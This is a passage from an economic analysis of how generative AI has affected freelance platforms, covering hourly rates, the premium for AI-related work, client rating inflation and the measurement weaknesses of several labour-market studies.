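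The human capital result is less convincing because the researchers again add 1 to the number of contracts before taking logarithms. Suppose the stronger freelancers averaged four contracts a quarter and the weaker ones half a contract. If both groups lost 10 percent of their work to AI, the measured gap would still narrow by about 0.05, most of the reported 0.064. This problem affects the price result less because the high-priced and low-priced groups had more similar numbers of contracts.

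The evidence is also limited because exposure varies only between 102 job categories, however many people work in each. To see how often chance alone would produce such results, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the categories 2,000 times. The change in the price gap was at least as large as the real one in 41 percent of shuffles for the whole period and 12 percent for the last year. Only 0.5 percent of shuffles matched both of the last year's results, so the two together are stronger evidence than either alone.

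Another weakness is that the posted rates were collected only once, in March 2026. A translator who lowered her rate from $40 to $30 in 2024 counts as a $30 translator even in 2021. If the cut brought her more work, the study would show work shifting toward someone who seemed to have always charged $30. Rates earned on hourly contracts provide a partial check. Posted rates in 2026 correlate at 0.85 with rates earned before ChatGPT, so most freelancers kept roughly the same relative position. A typical freelancer's earned rate varied by about $8 over time, while posted rates varied by $46 between freelancers. But $8 is a fifth of a $40 rate, so meaningful cuts or increases are still possible.

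The data also exclude closed accounts, so if expensive translators closed theirs more often than cheap ones, the study understates the drop in demand for expensive work. The Shapley value of price was already changing differently in exposed fields before ChatGPT's release, though these earlier changes were only about a seventh as large as the later effect.

Siddiq and Zhang cannot track individual clients, so the shift toward cheaper freelancers could mean that the same clients now choose cheaper freelancers, or that clients who used to hire expensive ones have left the platform.

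### How the average can fall when nobody cuts a rate

When work moves to cheaper freelancers, the average hourly rate that clients pay falls even if no freelancer changes their rate. This is a composition effect, like the ones that change the average price per job. Suppose one translator charges $50 an hour, another charges $25, and each works 40 hours a month. The average paid rate is $37.50. If ten hours move from the first translator to the second, the average falls 8 percent, to $34.38.

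The first translator's hourly rate has not changed, but their income has fallen by a quarter. A study that tracked each person's rate would find no effect of AI on either translator, while a study of the average rate would find a pay cut even though neither translator's rate had fallen.

The shift that Siddiq and Zhang estimate would have a smaller effect. Suppose the more expensive half of freelancers charge $60, the cheaper half charge $20, and both work the same number of hours. If the expensive half lose 8 percent of their hours relative to the cheaper half, as in the final year's estimate, the average hourly rate falls from $40 to about $39.20, or 2 percent. A much larger fall in a field's average rate would suggest that freelancers had also cut their rates or the mix of work had changed. Siddiq and Zhang warn that stronger price competition may eventually force freelancers to charge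 less.

### The premium for AI-related work

Upwork's figures on hourly pay are more optimistic. Its *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) reports that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40 percent more per hour on average than those doing other work. A year later, Upwork put the premium at 34 percent. Both figures compare different groups of people, and neither publication describes adjusting for occupation or experience.

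A premium of this size can arise even if AI work pays no more than other work in the same field. Suppose software work pays $60 an hour and writing pays $30, whether or not it involves AI:

| | Share in software | Share in writing | Average hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related work | 80% | 20% | $54 |
| Other work | 30% | 70% | $39 |

The AI-related average is 38 percent higher only because more of that work is in software.

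Chin and colleagues' comparison suggests that something like this explains part of the premium. The hourly rates that clients post for AI-related work are about 9 percent higher on average, but only about 1.5 percent higher within the same subcategory and month. The premium in what freelancers earn is much larger, at 34 to 40 percent. This may be partly because clients hire more expensive people for AI work than their posts suggest. Chin and colleagues use the middle of a client's posted range, so an offer of $30 to $60 counts as $45 even if the client hires someone at $60. They also leave out the highest 1 percent of posted rates, which could lower the measured premium if many of those rates are for AI specialists.

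The people who earn the premium were often well paid already. Kelly Monahan, then head of Upwork's research institute, told Axios that the growth in AI earnings typically came from people with experience in the field, such as a machine learning expert who adds generative AI to their existing work. If that expert already charged 40 percent more than other freelancers, the premium doesn't measure what AI did for their pay, and it is an even weaker guide to what a translator would gain by learning to use ChatGPT.

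A premium for AI skills also existed before ChatGPT. Stephany and Teutloff (2022), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, studied 49,884 projects that US freelancers completed on a large platform between 2014 and 2022. They calculated wages from hourly jobs only. For each of 962 skills, they compared the hourly rates of projects that did and did not require it, adjusting for the year, the broad type of work and the freelancer's number of past projects. AI skills raised the rate by 21 percent on average.

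These were skills for building AI systems, such as programming languages and data analysis, rather than for using a chatbot. Stephany and Teutloff also find that a skill tends to be worth more when freelancers can combine it with many others, and when those others are well paid. The 21 percent could partly reflect ability, because the study compares projects by different people, and the best programmers may be the most likely to learn machine learning.

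Upwork's 2025 report comes closer to comparing pay over time. It states that freelancers whose jobs involve at least 25 percent coding earn 11 percent more for the same coding jobs than in November 2022. US consumer prices rose by about 8 percent over that period, so most of the increase disappears after adjusting for inflation. The report does not explain how it identified the same jobs, and it attributes the increase to clients giving coders broader and more advanced work, which suggests that the jobs had changed.

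### Following the same freelancers

To find out whether AI raised freelancers' hourly rates, researchers would need to compare the same freelancers before and after ChatGPT, in more and less exposed fields. No published study appears to have done this. *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* follows individual freelancers and finds that those more exposed to AI began bidding on higher-value contracts. This doesn't establish that their hourly rates rose, because higher-value contracts may take more hours and clients may not pay what freelancers bid.

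Siddiq and Zhang have the data for a better test. About 39 percent of their contracts, or roughly 880,000 over five years, are hourly, and they observe the rates paid on many of them. They use these rates to check the 2026 snapshot, but do not estimate whether individual freelancers' rates rose or fell more in exposed fields. That estimate would separate changes in individual rates from shifts of work between higher-paid and lower-paid freelancers.

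It would still miss people like Ana, who keeps her posted rate at $40 but earns $60 an hour on fixed-price work. To measure that gain, researchers would need freelancers to record their time on fixed-price jobs, including time spent finding clients and correcting AI output. They would also need records from before those freelancers started using AI, which few are likely to have kept.

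## Client ratings and the value of a good reputation

If AI helps a translator deliver cleaner text, clients should leave better ratings. Ratings are the only measure in Qiao and colleagues' study that bears directly on the quality of the work, but they use past ratings to match workers and report no estimate of AI's effect on ratings in their main text. Hui and colleagues use ratings only as a control. The effect would be hard to estimate and harder to interpret, because nearly all ratings are already close to the maximum and clients' standards change over time.

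### Little room to rise

The table uses Qiao and colleagues' full sample. The last column compares months that have a rating with months that have a price.

| | Average rating (out of 5) | Standard deviation | Months with a rating | Share of all months | Share of months with a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 4.93 | 0.33 | 9,726 | 11% | 56% |
| Web developers | 4.85 | 0.49 | 25,458 | 15% | 72% |
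| Construction designers | 4.87 | 0.43 | 8,445 | 10% | 59% |

Even if AI made every translation perfect and every client gave five stars, the translators' average would rise by only 0.07.

A study of this size could easily miss such a small effect. If the matched translators and designers had ratings as often as the full sample, there would be about 3,700 monthly ratings to compare, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.05 stars. The matched translators averaged 4.91 stars before ChatGPT, so AI would have to close more than half of their gap to five stars before the improvement showed up.

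Most of the missing ratings come from months without work, but translators also lack a rating in 44 percent of the months when they took a paid job. Some clients never leave a rating. Other jobs may have been unfinished when the researchers collected the data, since a rating counts toward the month when the worker accepted the job. On Upwork, a full refund also keeps the client's feedback off the freelancer's profile. If some translators start delivering unchecked ChatGPT text and refund the angriest clients, their average rating might not fall.

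### What a change in ratings could mean

If a study found that translators' ratings rose or fell after ChatGPT's release, either change could have several causes, and only some of them involve better or worse work.

| Average rating | The work changed | The work did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | AI improves translations | Weak translators leave, prices fall, or clients become more lenient |
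| Falls | Translators deliver unchecked AI text | Clients expect more, or AI takes the easy jobs |
| Stays the same | Better work meets higher expectations | AI has no effect on quality or on standards |

Losing easy jobs can lower the average rating through a composition effect, like the one that raises the average price. If 60 simple jobs average 4.95 stars and 40 complex ones average 4.80, the overall average is 4.89. If half of the simple jobs disappear, the overall average drops to 4.86, even though clients are as happy as before with each kind of job.

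The opposite happens when weak translators leave. If a tenth of translators average 4.5 stars and the rest average 4.97, the overall average rises from 4.92 to 4.97 when the weaker tenth leaves. As with prices, comparing each translator with their own earlier record would remove only this effect.

A client who can get a readable draft from ChatGPT in seconds may expect more from a freelancer, and give four stars to a translation that would once have earned five. Rajpal (2026) reports in *From Producing to Validating*, based on interviews with freelancers, that clients learn to spot machine-written text and complain about it. Rajpal also cites research in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they thought it had taken less effort. If clients rate work the same way, a freelancer could lose stars just because a client suspects AI was used.

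### Rating inflation

Ratings were rising long before ChatGPT. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where clients' average rating of freelancers rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of rated jobs with a perfect five stars rose from 33 to 85 percent. Average ratings also rose in the four other online marketplaces they had data on, including one for home rentals.

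Clients might have become more satisfied, or they might have started giving more stars for the same work. To find out which, the researchers looked for other evidence of what clients thought.

For a time, the platform privately asked clients whether they would hire the freelancer again. About 15 percent answered "definitely not" or "probably not", yet fewer than 4 percent publicly gave three stars or less. Of the clients who said "definitely not", 28 percent publicly gave four stars or more. The platform later asked for a private score from 0 to 10 instead. Over nine months, the average private score fell, while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly.

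Clients' written comments cover the whole period. The researchers trained a model on comments from a short early period to predict star ratings, then applied it to later comments. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted only 4.25 for the later comments. The researchers estimate that the other 0.61 stars, about 68 percent of the increase, came from inflation. For example, clients who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The exact share is uncertain, since an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the increase to lower standards.

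The explanation Filippas and colleagues give is that a bad rating hurts the freelancer, and the client feels some of that harm. In their model, a client whose job went badly gives a good rating anyway if

b ≤ c × Δw

where b is the value the client places on being honest, Δw is the income the freelancer would lose because of a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss that the client feels. The client may feel it out of sympathy or because the freelancer complains.

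A change announced in March 2015 helps to separate these two motives. The platform would publish freelancers' average private scores, but update them only after every five new scores so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. Since freelancers could rarely identify a critic, sympathy seems the more likely reason for the rise.

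Difference-in-differences removes rating inflation only if inflation raises ratings equally in every field, which is unlikely when some fields are closer to five stars than others. Suppose clients everywhere become more lenient and every field's gap to five stars halves. Translators gain 0.04 stars, construction designers 0.06 and web developers 0.07. Compared with designers, translators would seem to have lost about 0.03 stars and developers to have gained 0.01. The signs would match Qiao and colleagues' results for jobs and earnings, even though AI had no effect on ratings.

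The five-star ceiling also makes it hard to test whether AI makes freelancers' work more alike. If it does, their ratings should move closer together, but rating inflation has the same effect as more freelancers reach five stars.

Qiao and colleagues collected clients' comments along with the ratings, so they could check whether the same words now come with more stars. This check has a new weakness for the years after ChatGPT, because clients can have a chatbot write the comment, and its polite wording may make a mediocre job sound excellent.

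### What blind grading measures

Experiments avoid most of these problems. Researchers give everyone the same task, randomly choose who may use AI, and have graders score the results without knowing who used it.

In a 2023 experiment, Noy and Zhang had 453 professionals write short pieces such as press releases, some of them with ChatGPT. Graders scored the work of those with ChatGPT about 18 percent higher on average, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. The experiment used the original ChatGPT, so its results are a poor guide to how current models affect quality.

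Brookings also cites two studies from 2025. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant was older than ChatGPT, and the company introduced it gradually rather than at random. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it.

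Blind grading measures quality better than client ratings do because every piece of work gets a score and the mix of tasks is fixed. The graders have no reason to spare the writer's feelings, and they don't know what the work cost. But they aren't the client, who may give a press release the same five stars as before even if graders score it 18 percent higher. Freelancers with several deadlines may also check AI text less carefully than people in an experiment.

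### Ratings of freelancers who bid on AI jobs

Freelancers on Freelancer.com who had bid on AI-related jobs seem to have had much higher ratings than those who had not. Zhu and colleagues report in their introduction that the overall ratings were 5.14 times as high, but their detailed results give averages of 1.397 and 0.248 out of 5, a ratio of 5.63.

Neither average is plausible for freelancers whom clients have rated, since such ratings cluster near five. The researchers don't say how they treat unrated freelancers, but the averages make sense if those freelancers count as zero. In that case, if rated freelancers average 4.9, about 29 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the others have a rating. The ratio would then show that bidders on AI jobs are more likely to have a rating, but almost nothing about how good their ratings are.

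They are more likely to have one because they bid far more. Their bids gave them an average of 490 links to clients, compared with 10 for the rest. Frequent bidding also makes a person more likely to end up in the AI group. Only 1.7 percent of posts after ChatGPT's release were AI-related, so someone who bids on 10 random posts has about a 16 percent chance of bidding on an AI-related one, while someone who bids on 490 is almost certain to.

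The comparison therefore shows who bids on AI jobs, but it is not evidence that AI improved anyone's work. Many of the ratings may date from before ChatGPT. A fairer test would take only freelancers who already had ratings and compare the ratings they received before and after starting AI-related work, with similar freelancers as a comparison group.

### How AI could make a good rating worth less

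The value of ratings to a freelancer can change even if the ratings barely do. Filippas and colleagues designed their model to explain rating inflation, but it also shows how this could happen.

In their numerical example, half of the freelancers are strong and succeed at 80 percent of jobs, and half are weak and succeed at 20 percent. Suppose a successful job is worth $100 to the client and a failed one is worth nothing. Clients see a freelancer's last rating and pay what they expect the work to be worth. For simplicity, assume that all clients rate honestly. Then AI raises the weak freelancers' success rate to 60 percent.

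| Weak freelancers' success rate | Price after a good rating | Price after a bad rating | Value of a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $68.00 | $32.00 | $36.00 |
| 60% | $71.43 | $66.67 | $4.76 |

The share of jobs with a good rating rises from 50 to 70 percent, but a good rating is worth 87 percent less now that clients can expect decent work from almost anyone.

Clients may also rate more honestly. Because the freelancer has less at stake, Δw is smaller, so fewer clients will cover up a bad experience. AI could therefore improve the work and still lower some ratings.

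These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured on a real platform how much AI has narrowed the gap between freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang's finding that reputation and credentials matter less in hiring fits the model, but it could have other explanations.

### Did top freelancers lose more?

If a good record is now worth less, the freelancers with the best records should lose the most. Hui and colleagues report signs of this among writers on Upwork. For those with a "Top Rated" badge, the coefficient on monthly jobs after ChatGPT's release is −0.041, compared with −0.017 for other writers. Brookings describes high-skill freelancers as "disproportionately affected".

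These coefficients mainly reflect the number of jobs lost, not the percentage, so badge holders lost about 2.4 times as many jobs as other writers. But badge holders have an established record, so they plausibly had more than 2.4 times as many jobs to begin with. If so, they lost a smaller percentage than other writers, and the badge may have protected them.

The result is a little more surprising because the researchers observed who had a badge only in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Writers who had lost less work were more likely to have a badge by then, which should have made badge holders' losses look smaller.

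Upwork's success rate, a second measure calculated from past jobs, has the same problem as the ratings on Freelancer.com. The rate averages 62 percent with a standard deviation of 46 points, so nearly all the values must be close to 0 or 100. Many of the zeros are probably freelancers without a score. The estimated effect on jobs is −0.006 for a writer at zero and about −0.03 for one at 100 percent, but writers without a score probably had little work to lose. In the 2023 version, Hui and colleagues divided writers at the median success rate instead, and the effect on the upper half was only 0.002 more negative, a difference that was not statistically significant.

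Other measures of reputation are no clearer. Writers with more past jobs did not lose significantly more, and neither did designers with a badge after the release of image generators. Higher past earnings do predict a larger loss, but the figure that INFORMS quotes, an additional 0.5 percent drop in jobs for each 1 percent increase in past earnings, exaggerates the effect in the same way as the figure for income.

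### Experienced translators and web developers

Qiao and colleagues' results by experience have the same problem. The additional effect on accepted jobs for experienced translators was −0.102, but much of that may be because they had more jobs to lose. For experienced web developers, the additional effect was +0.009, with a margin of error of about ±0.045. The researchers conclude that AI helped developers about equally, whatever their experience.

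But equal coefficients imply different percentage gains when one group has more work. If experienced developers averaged 0.6 jobs a month and the others 0.2, the coefficients would correspond to gains of about 18 percent for experienced developers and 36 percent for the others, after correcting for the 1 added to job counts. The doubts about construction design as a comparison group apply to both figures, but less to the gap between them. Less experienced developers may therefore have gained more, which would fit the experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most.

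If experienced translators did lose a larger share of their work, data on bids could help show which of Qiao and colleagues' two explanations is right. Translators who left by choice would have bid less, while those whose experience had lost its value would have kept bidding and won less often. Qiao and colleagues have no data on bids. The studies of who changes fields don't resolve the question either, because they define skill differently and reach opposite results.

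Hui and colleagues offer further explanations for the results among writers. Top freelancers may do different work that is easier for AI. Less skilled freelancers may have adopted AI faster and kept some clients that way. Top freelancers also charged more per job and did not cut their prices much after AI arrived, so clients who saw little difference in quality had a reason to hire someone cheaper. The researchers cannot tell which of these mattered because they do not observe who used AI or what wages were offered.

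The price explanation seems to fit the other evidence best, since work on Upwork also appears to have moved toward cheaper freelancers in fields exposed to AI. It holds only if cheaper freelancers now produce work almost as good as that of top freelancers, which ratings cannot confirm when nearly everyone has five stars. Researchers could test this by hiring translators with strong and weak records to translate the same text, letting them work as they normally do, and having graders compare the translations without knowing who produced them.
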